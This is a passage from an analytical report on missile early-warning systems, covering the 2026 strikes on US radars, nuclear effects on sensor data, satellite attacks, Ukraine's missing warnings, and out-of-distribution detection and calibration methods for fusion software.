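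The Associated Press analysis by Reo and colleagues remains the fullest public account. They used satellite images from several providers and spoke to four regional officials. They conclude that Iran concentrated at first on early-warning systems and aircraft hangars, hit and apparently destroyed the radar in Jordan, and significantly damaged the one in Qatar. They could not establish whether the Qatar radar was beyond use. Replacing either would be slow. The US Army had only 13 AN/TPY-2 radars worldwide, and price estimates for one range from $250 million (TWZ) to about $500 million (Associated Press).

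The damage in Qatar is harder for a fusion model to handle than total destruction would be. Militarnyi's *Iran Damages U.S. Strategic AN/FPS-132 Radar in Qatar* notes that the radar's other two faces may still have worked, depending on the state of the equipment inside. If so, the radar would have kept sending good data about two-thirds of the horizon and nothing about the rest.

### Did warning get worse?

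The satellites seem to have kept working. In April, General Whiting said that they were detecting Iranian launches and that his command was passing on the information in real time. He runs the system, so he is not a neutral witness, but no public evidence contradicts him. If he is right, the war was a rough natural experiment in how missile warning works when the infrared satellites are intact but some of the radars are lost.

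The only public measurements come from civilian alerts in Israel, where people first receive a phone message about a launch from Iran and then hear a siren if they are in danger. NEWSru.co.il's *Ракетные обстрелы из Ирана* reported that in three attacks on the evening of 6 March, the message came about 2 minutes before the siren instead of the usual 10. In Globes' *למה התקצר זמן ההתרעה לפני אזעקה?*, Ran Kochav, a former commander of Israel's air defences, said that warning time shortens when a sensor, a communications link or the fusion component fails, and that damage to American radars might be responsible.

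The Israeli army gave operational reasons and denied a malfunction. The Times of Israel called a link to the radars highly unlikely, because Iran had damaged them days earlier and alerts during overnight attacks had come at the usual time. That is a good argument against a simple link, since a disabled radar should not recover overnight. But on 11 March, Dawn's *‘More malfunctions’ in Israel’s early-warning system as strikes continue* (2026) carried an Al Jazeera correspondent's report that sirens had failed to sound. She said Israelis blamed the radar strikes. The army was still investigating. According to a later Jerusalem Post explainer (2026), advance alerts usually arrive at least five minutes before the siren, so any loss of warning was probably not permanent.

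Kochav also said that officers must decide when to issue the first alert and how many sensors to base it on. That decision could connect the technical and operational explanations for the shorter warning. If officers normally wait for a second sensor and that sensor is missing, they may wait longer for another one, even though a satellite detected the launch at once. Neither Israel nor the United States has published detection times for individual launches, so whether this happened is unknown.

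Warning can also fail when every sensor is intact. In September 2025, months before Iran hit the radar in Qatar, the American military did not learn of an Israeli ballistic missile strike on Doha until the missiles were on their way. TWZ's *New Info On How U.S. Military Was Caught Off Guard* reports that the military was focused on Iran at the time. A comparison of warning before and after the radar strikes would have to account for such failures.

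The inspector general credits American and allied defences with intercepting more than 6,000 drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles, according to Khaama Press' *First US Inspector General Report Says Iran Campaign Cost $33.4 Billion* (2026). The network therefore still functioned in some form, but these totals do not show how many alerts came late or how many tracks operators misjudged. Recordings from the campaign could be valuable for training because few archives contain real attacks observed with damaged sensors, although they would contain shorter-range missiles and no nuclear explosions.

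### What the first explosions would do to the data

A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere releases radiation that knocks electrons loose from air molecules. Radio waves travel through a cloud of free electrons differently from the way they travel through ordinary air. The electrons delay a radar's echo, so the target appears too far away. To a good approximation:

range error in metres = 40.3 × N ÷ f²

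N is the number of free electrons in a column one metre square along the radar's line of sight, and f is the radar's frequency in hertz. On an ordinary day N might be 10¹⁷, which gives a range error of about 20 metres for an early-warning radar near 440 million hertz. If an explosion increased N a hundredfold, the error would be about 2 km. If that increase took a minute, the target would also seem to have an extra outward speed of about 34 metres a second, which would spoil an impact prediction.

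At 10 billion hertz, close to the frequency of an AN/TPY-2, the same disturbance would produce an error of only about 4 metres. High-frequency radars are therefore a valuable backup in these conditions, but Iran's strikes show how easily they can be lost in a war. A radar that used two widely separated frequencies could also estimate N and subtract most of the error, as some GPS receivers do.

Besides delaying a radar's signal, free electrons collide with air molecules and absorb some of the signal's energy, both on the way out and on the way back. Echo strength drops with the fourth power of distance, so if absorption made the echo a hundred times weaker, a radar that could detect a missile at 5,000 km would detect it only within about 1,600 km. Ionised patches can also scatter the beam and produce echoes of their own. A single explosion could therefore leave one radar with biased readings,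 another with noisy readings and a third with none. The disturbance fades as the electrons recombine, which takes seconds to hours depending on the altitude and the radar's frequency.

Infrared satellites would instead have to detect objects against the extremely bright fireball and the heated and excited air around it, which can glow over a wide area after the flash. A faint object is harder to detect against a brighter background because random variation in the light grows with the square root of its intensity. If the background becomes 100 times brighter, the variation grows tenfold, and an object must be about ten times brighter to stand out equally well. For SBIRS, this would raise the assumed detection threshold from 6 to 60 kW/sr. The hypersonic glider that Tracy and Wright simulated, at about 370 kW/sr, would still be detectable, but Candler and Leyva's version, at 22 kW/sr, would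 not. This estimate assumes that the detector doesn't saturate and that the glow is smooth. Uneven glow could be worse, because software might mistake a moving bright patch for a target.

A nuclear explosion could therefore degrade radar and infrared data at the same time, causing the disturbed hours in the earlier calculation. It would also split the data from an attack into two distributions. Tracks recorded before the first explosion may resemble peacetime data, but later tracks may not, even if all the missiles are identical. American satellites carry instruments that detect nuclear explosions, so the software could at least receive the time when conditions changed. Correcting for the change is harder. The last high-altitude nuclear tests took place in 1962, so engineers would have to rely on old measurements and simulations.

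### A fusion model with a missing input

A fusion model that has always received complete data may treat a missing stream as meaningful. Suppose a satellite and a radar each register 99 out of 100 real missiles and 1 out of 1,000 false tracks. Before either reports, the odds that a track is real are 1 to 1,000. The satellite then registers the track.

| State of the radar | Likelihood ratio that the model uses for the radar | Chance that the track is real |
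|---|---|---|
| Working, and it registers the track | 990 | 99.9 per cent |
| Working, and it registers nothing | 0.01 | 1 per cent |
| Destroyed, and the model ignores it | 1 | 50 per cent |
| Destroyed, but the software enters "no detection" | 0.01 | 1 per cent |

"No detection" from a working radar is strong evidence against a missile. If the software enters the same value for a destroyed radar, the model lowers its estimated chance of a missile from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, even though the radar sent no data. Repeating the last value received is no better, because if the sky was empty when the radar was destroyed, the model will keep receiving "no detection" as though the radar still worked.

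A model can be given an extra input that is 1 when the radar is lost and 0 otherwise, but it can learn to use that input only if some training examples include radar loss. Training adjusts the weight on an input in proportion to its value. If the radar was working in every example, the new input was always 0, so the model learned nothing about how to respond to a 1.

Sensor dropout adds the missing examples to the training data. Engineers blank the radar in perhaps one example out of five and set the extra input to 1. The model then has to classify those tracks from satellite data alone, and with enough examples it should learn to give a missing radar a likelihood ratio near 1. Driverless-car researchers test similar methods by blanking a camera or laser scanner and counting how many objects the software still finds. There is no known public test of this kind on missile-warning software,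 but the numbers in the table can be used to check which cases sensor dropout would cover.

It would handle the destroyed radar in Jordan. It would not handle the damaged one in Qatar if two of its three faces still worked, because the radar would still count as present. If a missile approached through the third of the horizon that the broken face had covered, the radar would detect nothing and the model would apply a ratio of 0.01 when the correct figure is 1. Engineers who thought of this could blank one face at a time in training, and many probably would after 2026.

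Jamming needs a different remedy from sensor loss, because blanking the radar's data in training doesn't prepare a model for extra false alarms, biased readings or a convincing false picture. Suppose the radar detects 99% of real missiles, and jamming raises its false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. A detection would then be 9.9 times as likely with a missile present as without one, but the model would still use the old ratio of 990 and give the detection 100 times too much weight. Engineers could also add simulated noise and bias in training, but they would have to guess the amounts, and a model that learned to discount odd-looking readings would still accept false ones that looked normal.

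Independent dropping also produces very few large failures. If engineers blank each of six radars at random in 10 per cent of examples, all six will be missing in only one example per million. Raising the rate to 50 per cent increases that to 1 in 64, but all six will then be working in only 1 in 64 examples too. It would be better to blank radars in groups that share a region, a communications link or exposure to the same explosion. Random dropping also removes radars equally often with and without an attack, so the model learns that a lost radar is no evidence of an attack.

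## Attacks on satellites and what a silent sensor means

A lost sensor can be evidence of an attack, because a country planning to fire missiles has a reason to disable the sensors that would detect them. That evidence is hardest to interpret with satellites, because they sometimes go silent on their own and nobody can visit one to find out why.

### What counterspace weapons do to the data

Counterspace weapons interfere with satellites or destroy them. For a warning system, the main difference between them is what happens to the data.

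| Effect | What the warning centre receives | Public example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary blinding | Washed-out images from part of the view, while the satellite otherwise reports normally | Russia says its Peresvet laser can blind satellites |
| Lost communications | Nothing, though the satellite may still be recording | A cyberattack disabled tens of thousands of Viasat modems as Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 |
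| Permanent loss | Nothing from then on, and perhaps new debris on tracking radars | China in 2007 and Russia in 2021 each destroyed one of their own satellites |

The Secure World Foundation's yearly survey, *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2025), found that countries at war were using only non-destructive counterspace capabilities. General Whiting's account of persistent jamming in Ukraine and Iran in 2026 fits that finding. This complicates missile warning, because jamming and lost links leave no debris and can look much like an ordinary fault.

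Blinding can be ambiguous too. In late 1975, intense infrared light from the western Soviet Union repeatedly flooded the sensors of American warning satellites, once for hours. Some press reports suggested that the source was a laser, but the Pentagon concluded that the light came from burning gas pipelines.

### A few high satellites or hundreds of low ones

The six SBIRS satellites circle the Earth once a day, about 36,000 km above the equator, so each stays over the same spot and an opponent knows years in advance where it will be. Losing one would remove the constant view of any area its neighbours did not also cover, and a replacement would take years to build.

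Distance gives satellites in geostationary orbit some protection, because a rocket from the ground needs hours to reach them, compared with minutes for a low orbit. A spacecraft already stationed nearby has no such delay. In January 2022 the Chinese satellite Shijian-21 towed a dead Chinese navigation satellite out of geostationary orbit. This was a useful service, but it also showed that one spacecraft can move another.

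A large constellation in low orbit can keep watching a launch area after losing some of its satellites. Suppose that four satellites have the area in view at any moment and that two are enough to locate a missile. If 10 per cent of the constellation has failed at random, fewer than two of the four will be working only 0.4 per cent of the time. If half has failed, this rises to 31 per cent, though the gaps in coverage move as the satellites orbit.

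These figures assume that satellites fail independently. Satellites in a constellation usually share software, ground stations and data links, and a fault in any of these can stop every satellite at once. On 24 July 2025, SpaceX's Starlink network, with thousands of satellites, went down worldwide for about two and a half hours because its internal software failed. If a shared fault stops a warning constellation for 1 hour in every 10,000, adding satellites cannot reduce the rate of total loss below that.

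Satellites at similar heights are also exposed to similar radiation. In 1962 the American nuclear test Starfish Prime, 400 km up, filled low orbits with radiation that damaged several satellites, some over months. American officials have said since 2024 that Russia is developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon. Such a weapon would threaten a low constellation far more than the six high satellites. Keeping both kinds therefore makes sense, though the benefit shrinks if one ground system processes the data from both.

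### Missing data as evidence

Informative missingness is absence of data that is itself evidence about what is happening. Its opposite is random failure, in which data go missing equally often whether or not there is an attack. As a likelihood ratio:

ratio for silence = P(silence given an attack) ÷ P(silence given no attack)

If sensors fail at random, the ratio is 1 and a model can safely ignore the gap, but the ratio is above 1 if attackers target the sensors.

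Models can learn from gaps in data when the archive includes enough outcomes. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data due to processes within the healthcare system*, studied laboratory tests at two Boston hospitals. For 118 of 174 tests, the time at which a doctor ordered the test predicted the patient's survival better than the result did. Doctors order tests at odd hours when they are worried, so even the existence of a record was informative. Researchers could detect this pattern because the hospitals knew which patients had survived. A warning agency has records of satellite faults but none of an opponent disabling its satellites before a nuclear attack.

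Without such records, engineers have to choose how the model treats silence. A model trained to ignore dropouts uses a ratio of 1 and discards any evidence of attack the silence provides. If faults silence each satellite in 1 hour out of 100,000, a model that treats every silence as hostile would raise a false alarm about once every two years with six satellites, but once every two weeks with 300. In a large constellation, a single silent satellite is routine, so the pattern of silences matters more, such as whether all the silent satellites had been over the same country.

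### One silent satellite

Suppose one of the high satellites stops sending data. Faults cause this in 1 hour out of 100,000. An attack on the satellite would cause it with probability 0.3, since some attacks fail and others take effect later. The likelihood ratio in favor of an attack is then 0.3 ÷ 0.00001, or 30,000.

| Situation | Prior chance of an attack on the satellite in that hour | Fault rate per hour | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an attack is the cause |
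|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 0.3 per cent |
| Crisis | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 75 per cent |
| Crisis during a solar storm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 3 per cent |

The satellite sends no data in any of the three cases, so a model that received only the satellite's data would have to give the same answer for all of them. To do better, it needs the political situation and the space weather as inputs, and it must have learned how much weight to give them. Solar storms can make many satellites fail at once. In February 2022, one led to the loss of about 40 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites.

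Engineers can estimate the fault rate from years of operation, but nobody has observed the attack figures (the two priors and the 0.3), and the answer depends heavily on them. In the crisis case without a storm, a prior ten times higher raises the answer from 75 to 97 per cent. If the prior and the 0.3 are both ten times lower, the answer drops to 3 per cent. Analysts who agreed on every measurement could therefore disagree completely about whether an attack had taken place.

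A second silent satellite is strong evidence of an attack only if the two are unlikely to fail together for some other reason. Suppose an attack on both would silence both in the same hour with probability 0.2, and the prior for such an attack is again 1 in 10 million. If independent faults would silence both in only 1 hour out of 10 billion, the chance of an attack is 99.5 per cent, even in peacetime. But if a shared ground station also fails in 1 hour out of a million, silencing both, the chance falls to 2 per cent. If an engineer overlooked that ground station, the system would raise a false alarm with 99.5 per cent confidence whenever the station failed.

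Waiting an hour would help distinguish a fault from an attack, but an ICBM lands in half that time. If sensors recover within an hour from nine in ten faults but only two in ten successful attacks, silence that lasts longer than an hour multiplies the odds of an attack by eight. In the storm case, that would raise the probability of an attack from 3 per cent to about 19 per cent.

### Entanglement

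An attack on a warning satellite may or may not be part of a nuclear attack. James Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) examines how leaders could mistake one case for the other. Entanglement means that nuclear and conventional forces depend on the same equipment. American warning satellites watch for nuclear missiles, but they also detect conventional ones and alert missile defences. An opponent in a conventional war therefore has a reason to disable them so that more of its missiles get through. The United States would also lose part of its nuclear warning, and its leaders might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming.

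Acton worries that each side could then act defensively and alarm the other. The United States might disperse its bombers or threaten nuclear use, and the opponent might read that as preparation for a first strike. American policy adds to the danger, because the Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review listed attacks on warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that could lead the United States to consider using nuclear weapons.

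This danger can deter attacks on the satellites only if the opponent recognises it. Cunningham and Fravel (2019), in *Dangerous Confidence?*, found that Chinese strategists doubt that anyone could control a nuclear war once it began, but are confident that a conventional war with the United States would stay conventional. An opponent with that confidence might see little risk in disabling a satellite.

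A second reply is that recent attacks on ground-based nuclear warning radars did not lead to nuclear use. Ukraine damaged a Russian radar in 2024, and Iran damaged an American one in 2026. But neither attacker had nuclear weapons, so Russia and the United States had little reason to expect a nuclear attack by the same country to follow. The incidents show that a nuclear power can lose a warning radar without using nuclear weapons, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen in a war between two nuclear powers.

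The final step is also open to doubt. American submarines at sea could retaliate after a first strike, so a president would not have to launch anything just because some satellites had gone silent. Suppose analysts think that 1 in 20 attacks on a warning satellite would be a prelude to a nuclear strike. Even the 75 per cent chance of an attack in the crisis case then implies less than a 4 per cent chance that a nuclear strike is coming. That seems far too low to justify launching missiles, but it might well justify dispersing bombers, which is how Acton's spiral begins. His argument is therefore stronger as an account of how a crisis could worsen than as a prediction of nuclear war.

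Governments could also use separate satellites for nuclear warning and conventional missile defence, so that the meaning of an attack on either would be clearer. This would cost more and give up some redundancy, and it would work only if the opponent believed the two were separate.

### Ukraine's missing warnings

In October 2026, in the middle of a war, Ukraine had to work out what missing warnings meant. It relies on American infrared satellites for notice of Russian ballistic missile launches. The aviation expert Anatolii Khrapchynskyi told RBC-Ukraine that the satellites detect a plume 10 to 20 seconds after launch, and that the data then travel through Buckley in Colorado, over a secure military network and through communications centres in Europe before reaching Ukrainian displays. Either a fault or a decision at any of these points can leave Kyiv without an alert.

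Late on 12 October, five missiles hit Kyiv before the sirens sounded. *The Great Political Game*, from UA.News (2026), reports that two people died and that Ukraine's own radars detected the missiles only during the attack. According to The Straits Times' *Allies failed to warn Ukraine of impending missile attack, Zelensky says*, several news organisations had reported American threats to cut off intelligence unless Ukraine stopped attacking Russian oil refineries. The timing made a political explanation plausible, but on 14 October, UA.News' *How do missile early-warning systems work* (2026) still described the cause as unknown and listed a technical fault, a delay in transmission and "other reasons" as possibilities.

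Officials soon offered several explanations. Ukraine's air force blamed a technical fault on its partners' side, while the foreign minister blamed the type of weapon. A Ukrainian official quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *US resumes intel sharing on Russian missile launches with Ukraine, Zelensky says* said the Americans claimed not to have seen the launch. Sources in CBS News' *U.S. may have withheld warnings to Ukraine of Russian strikes* said American officials had cited bad weather, an explanation the Ukrainians did not believe. The same sources mentioned an earlier failure that year, which Washington had attributed to the demands of the Middle East.

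The gaps did not follow a simple pattern. The system seemed to work again on the night after CBS's sources said it had failed. President Zelensky said on 18 October that warnings had been missing during attacks for three days but had resumed. The next night, 16 ballistic missiles struck the Kyiv region, and the air force said it had received no warning of the first wave but had been warned of the second, according to Cyprus Mail's *Zelenskiy says Ukraine got no warning as Russia launches major attack* (2026). The presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov described one warning that came a minute before impact, in UA.News' *Flash explained what the problem remains with intelligence data from the U.S*. (A ballistic missile flying 300 km is in the air for only about four minutes, so a delay that would hardly matter for an ICBM can use up all the warning time.)

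In the official American explanation, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Ukraine's early-warning system had had a software problem some nights earlier and that US European Command was examining it. He did not know what had happened on 19 October, Babel's *The US Secretary of State says there may have been problems* reports. He denied any pause in sharing. Fakti.bg's *Marco Rubio* noted that Washington had not said whether the fault had been fixed or had affected that night's attack. On 20 October Zelensky said that the warnings were back (Murdoch, 2026, *US restores ballistic missile warnings to Ukraine*).

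| Possible cause | What Kyiv would expect to receive | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites missed the launch | No warning for some missile types or in some weather | Plausible for 12 October, when Russia fired S-400s, air-defence missiles with smaller motors than most ballistic missiles |
| Software or link fault | Irregular gaps and late messages | Fits well, but the two governments blamed different systems |
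| Complete cut-off | No warnings at all | Fits badly, because some warnings arrived |
| Selective withholding | Almost any pattern | Fits, but so would most other patterns |

Báo Mới's *Châu Âu bất lực, Ukraine phụ thuộc hoàn toàn vào hệ thống* gives the missed-launch explanation some independent support, reporting that American intelligence admits its network has missed Russian launches before. Beskrestnov thought the gaps were probably deliberate pressure. If an intermittent fault and selective withholding would produce these gaps equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the gaps favor neither explanation. Ukrainian officials' suspicion was reasonable because they had just heard the threats, but the gaps themselves added little support for it.

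The records at each point on the route could probably settle the question. If an American archive contains the detection and the time someone sent the warning, the fault lay farther along the route, but Kyiv cannot read that archive. A regular test message would at least let the recipient tell a dead link from a period without launches. It would not reveal a missed launch or a withheld warning, because the link works normally in both cases.

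Ukraine had more success diagnosing a related problem because it could repeat its measurements, whereas it could not arrange more missile attacks to test the warning system. During the same week, its forces began to lose service from Starshield, the military version of Starlink. Lidovky.cz's *Zelenskyj si stěžuje na výpadky Starshieldu, NATO slibuje nápravu* reports that the army found the failures were systematic, not random, and affected devices moving faster than 161 km/h (100 mph). A cut-off at such a round number looks much more like a setting than a fault.

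### Why wartime shifts come together

Ukraine lost missile warnings and some of its satellite communications in the same week. Some weeks later, hackers broke into its air-alert app, which then showed false alarms about radiation and a Russian Oreshnik missile, according to the Greek news site iefimerida. The sirens still worked. People in Kyiv had experienced both missile attacks without warning and false alarms within a short time, and a lesson based on only one of these failures would have misled them during the other.

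Wartime shifts occur together partly because a single war can increase the number of launches, degrade the readings and change what a silent sensor means. Testing these changes separately can hide the worst failures. Suppose a system detects 99 per cent of missiles when it loses only its satellites, because the radars still work, and 99 per cent when it loses only its radars, because the satellites still work. It would still detect nothing if it lost its satellites and radars at the same time.

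Testing every combination of conditions soon becomes impractical. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent require 10 single tests and 45 tests of pairs, but 1,023 tests to cover every combination. Twenty conditions require more than a million. Simulation can cover many of these combinations cheaply if it correctly represents how the conditions affect one another, but there is little wartime data to check whether it does.

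Wartime shifts also occur together because an opponent chooses some of them. If a system fails in 10 of 1,000 combinations of conditions, and the combinations arise at random, it will fail 1 per cent of the time. An opponent who knew those ten and could create them at will could make it fail every time. A real opponent would know less and could not control everything, so the true failure rate would lie somewhere in between, but average performance in random tests is little help in estimating it.

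An opponent's choice of when to attack also affects the silent-satellite calculation. A solar storm lowered the estimated chance of an attack from 75 to 3 per cent because the calculation assumed that attacks were no more likely in a storm than at other times. That assumption is wrong if an opponent might prefer to act when faults are common. If an attack were ten times as likely during a storm, the estimate would rise from 3 to 23 per cent. The tenfold increase is another number that nobody has observed, and it could change as soon as the opponent learned how the defender interprets storms.

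## Recognising unfamiliar data and deciding what to do with it

No agency can test warning software on every combination of wartime conditions, but engineers can try to make it detect when its input is unlike its training data. A useful system needs three separate abilities: detecting unfamiliar input, reporting a confidence that remains accurate, and acting sensibly on both. For example, a detector might correctly flag a new weapon while the classifier beside it still reports 97.6 per cent confidence in "space launch", and the crew might have no procedure for dealing with the contradiction.

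### Four ways to notice an unfamiliar input

The simplest method uses the classifier's own confidence. If its highest percentage is below a threshold, the software flags the input as out-of-distribution (OOD). This would not have worked in the forced-choice example, where an object from no known category still scored 97.6 per cent. A variant called the energy score keeps information that softmax discards:

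energy score = natural logarithm of the sum of e raised to each raw score

For raw scores of 2, 6 and 1, the energy score is 6.0. For raw scores of −8, −4 and −9, it is −4.0, even though softmax gives the same percentages for both sets. A threshold of 0 would flag the second set and accept the first. This helps only if a new object produces low raw scores, which ordinary training does not ensure.

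Another method measures how far an input is from known examples. It uses the network's last internal layer before the output, where each input has become a list of numbers. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, applied it as follows:

1. Run a set of reference examples, made in the same way as the training data, through the network and record the list of numbers for each.
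2. Scale every list to a length of 1.
3. Find the distance from each reference example to its nearest neighbour.
4. Set the threshold at the distance that only 1 per cent of the reference examples exceed.
5. Flag any new input that is farther than this from its nearest reference example.

Suppose the network reduces each track to two numbers, instead of the 256 used by the networks in the study. After scaling, four reference tracks are at (1, 0), (0.96, 0.28), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Each is 0.28 from its nearest neighbour, so engineers might set the threshold at 0.3.

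| New track before scaling | After scaling | Distance to nearest reference track | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 5) | (0.92, 0.38) | 0.11 | Accepted |
| (−3, 4) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.2 | Flagged |

A new weapon would pass the test if the network turned its track into numbers like (12, 5). This can happen because training adjusts the network only to separate the known categories, so the network may discard the feature that makes the weapon unusual. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes a related method that converts distances in the same layer into a probability of rejection, which in effect adds "none of these" to the classifier's options.

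Engineers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their answers. On a familiar track, five networks might put the probability of a missile at 98, 97, 99, 98 and 97 per cent. On an unfamiliar one, they might put it at 95, 20, 60, 85 and 10 per cent, because their training did not determine the answer. Rainey and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their starting points, and the networks' accuracy on real radar images ranged from 73 to 92 per cent. But networks trained on the same data share the same gaps, so all five would probably agree, wrongly, that a southbound orbital weapon was a satellite launch.

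A physical-consistency check compares the track with the laws of motion. A ballistic warhead above the atmosphere has no drag. After a minute, drag would put a glider travelling at 6 km/s about 3 km behind a prediction that assumes none. If the sensor's typical error is 300 metres, the gap is ten times that, too large to be ordinary noise. The check needs no examples of gliders, so it is useful for weapons that nobody has recorded. It would not flag an orbital weapon that had yet to brake. It also can't distinguish a strange object from a faulty sensor, because a drifting bias in the readings could produce the same gap.

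### Tests on radar images

Rainey and colleagues, who work mostly for US Navy and Air Force laboratories, tested whether the distance method could predict when a classifier would fail. They trained networks on simulated radar images of ten kinds of military vehicle, with heavy random noise added to each image. They counted how many images from several other collections the method flagged. The ranges below cover four of the networks.

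| Test images | Share flagged | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with the same added noise | 1 to 2 per cent | High |
| Simulated, without the noise | 48 to 92 per cent | Still high |
| Real radar images from similar angles | 16 to 32 per cent | Lower than on simulated images |
| Real radar images from a steeper angle | 82 to 96 per cent | Lower |
| Photographs of household objects, or pure noise | 100 per cent | Not applicable, since no category was correct |

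The method flagged everything that was plainly not a radar image of a vehicle. For images of vehicles, its flags did not reliably show whether the classifier would be right. It flagged more of the clean simulated images than of the real ones, yet the networks classified the simulated images better. On the steep-angle images, the network with the most flags was also the most accurate, though that collection had only 114 images of two vehicles, so the ranking of networks is weak evidence. An ICBM viewed from an unusual angle could similarly trigger a flag even if the classifier had labelled it correctly.

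The choice of network can matter more than the choice of detection method. *Open Horizons* (2025) compared four detection methods in image recognition by how often each ranked a random unknown image as more unfamiliar than a random known one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. With ResNet-50, an older network, the methods scored between 48 and 65 per cent, and the two distance methods did worst. With CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, all four scored between 84 and 88 per cent, and the distance methods did slightly better than the others.

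Some radar researchers train on the background alone and treat every target as unfamiliar. *GEPC* (2026) uses an image-generating model, with no extra training on radar, in a test where empty sea is the familiar class and any image containing a ship is OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection in Compound Clutter and Thermal Noise through Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports effective target detection under several kinds of noise, using a network that learns to compress and rebuild its input. Such a network tends to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, so a large error suggests that an input is unfamiliar. The approach suits missile warning in one respect, because archives contain plenty of empty scenes and very few attacks. But an unusual cloud also differs from the recorded background, so the 1983 alarm could have happened with such a detector too. No comparable public test on infrared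 missile-warning data was found for this report.

### When detection can be learned at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, in general, no algorithm can learn to detect every new kind of input from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if, as the number of familiar examples grows, some algorithm gets as close as desired to the lowest error its type of model can achieve. The same algorithm must do this in every scenario in a chosen collection. Each scenario has one distribution of familiar inputs and one of unfamiliar inputs, and the algorithm learns only from the familiar ones.

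No algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in every conceivable scenario, because in some scenarios they overlap with familiar ones. Suppose a certain reading is equally common among satellite launches and orbital weapons. The best rule accepts the reading as familiar if weapons make up 1 per cent of the launches, but flags it if they make up 99 per cent. The training data contain only satellite launches and are the same in both cases, so the algorithm produces the same rule for both and is wrong in one of them. This overlap result assumes that the type of model could produce one rule that handles the familiar data without error and another that flags all the unfamiliar data. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar results for a measure that does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are.

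Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility result that applies even without overlap. It covers the collection of all scenarios in which no reading can be both familiar and unfamiliar. It assumes a type of model that can fit only patterns of limited complexity, that could flag any given reading, and that can accept an unlimited number of readings as familiar. Neural networks usually meet these conditions when readings can vary continuously. The problem arises because any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the examples don't show whether a gap contains a new weapon or familiar readings that happened not to occur in training.

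The theorems still leave several ways for detection to succeed:

- If only finitely many different readings are possible, a large enough neural network can learn to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs that do not overlap. Digital sensors technically satisfy this condition, but ten measurements with 1,024 possible values each already allow about 10³⁰ combinations.
- If the familiar data can follow only a finite number of distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each of them, a single rule works nearly as well as possible against every type of unfamiliar input in the collection. Engineers would have to know what types to include.
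- If unfamiliar inputs are always at least some fixed distance from familiar ones, detection is learnable under fairly mild conditions, and the nearest-neighbour method is one that works.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed differ between scenarios. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs did not guarantee that detection could be learned, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection could be learned if there was a fixed gap between the two kinds of input, or if they did not overlap and there was a limit on how abruptly the frequency of readings could change. With a fixed gap, the paper's procedure in effect accepts a reading only if its distance from a training example is less than the width of the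 gap. If ten examples covered the range of one measurement, covering ten independent measurements could take ten billion.

These results suggest that a detector has a good chance of recognising a glider as unfamiliar halfway through its glide, when its path is very unlike a ballistic flight. A slightly modified ICBM is harder to recognise, and an orbital weapon on a satellite rocket may be impossible to recognise before it brakes. Engineers cannot measure how much a weapon that nobody has recorded differs from the data in their archive, so they cannot know in advance which case they will face. Fang and colleagues advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

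### Confidence that stays accurate

A warning system also needs accurate confidence scores on inputs that no detector flags. Engineers often correct an overconfident classifier by dividing its raw scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. With a temperature of 2, raw scores of 2, 6 and 1 become 1, 3 and 0.5, and the confidence in "space launch" falls from 97.6 to 82.1 per cent. Engineers choose the temperature that makes confidence match actual accuracy on a set of labelled tracks. If those tracks come from peacetime and the classifier's accuracy falls from 82 to 40 per cent in a war, it will still report 82 per cent confidence.

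Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, gives a set of possible answers and a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct one. Suppose engineers want a 90 per cent guarantee and have 99 labelled tracks that they did not use in training. For each track, they calculate a score of 100 minus the percentage that the classifier gave to the correct answer. They then take the 90th lowest score, which might be 70. For a new track, the software lists every answer with a score of 70 or less, which means the classifier gave it at least 30 per cent. If the classifier gave 55 per cent to "ballistic missile", 40 to "space launch" and 5 to "false track", the set would contain "ballistic missile" and "space launch".

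The guarantee holds if the new track is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 tracks is equally probable. Its true score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct answer. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor, although the sets will be larger.

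The guarantee holds only on average across all tracks. Real missiles are so rare that a system could meet a 99.9 per cent guarantee while leaving "missile" out of the set for every real missile. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating each category separately. A 99 per cent guarantee for missiles alone would require at least 99 recorded missiles, or about 20 months of data at five real events a month.

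A wartime track may not be exchangeable with peacetime ones. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured the effect of a shift in the data using 1,503 records of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 trials, they split the records at random and aimed for prediction ranges that would contain the correct answer 90 per cent of the time. Without a shift, the ranges contained it 90.2 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers drew the test records mainly from one part of the data, this fell to 82.2 per cent.

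They restored it to 90.8 per cent by giving more weight to calibration records that resembled the shifted ones. The weight for each reading is:

weight = how common the reading is in use ÷ how common it was in calibration

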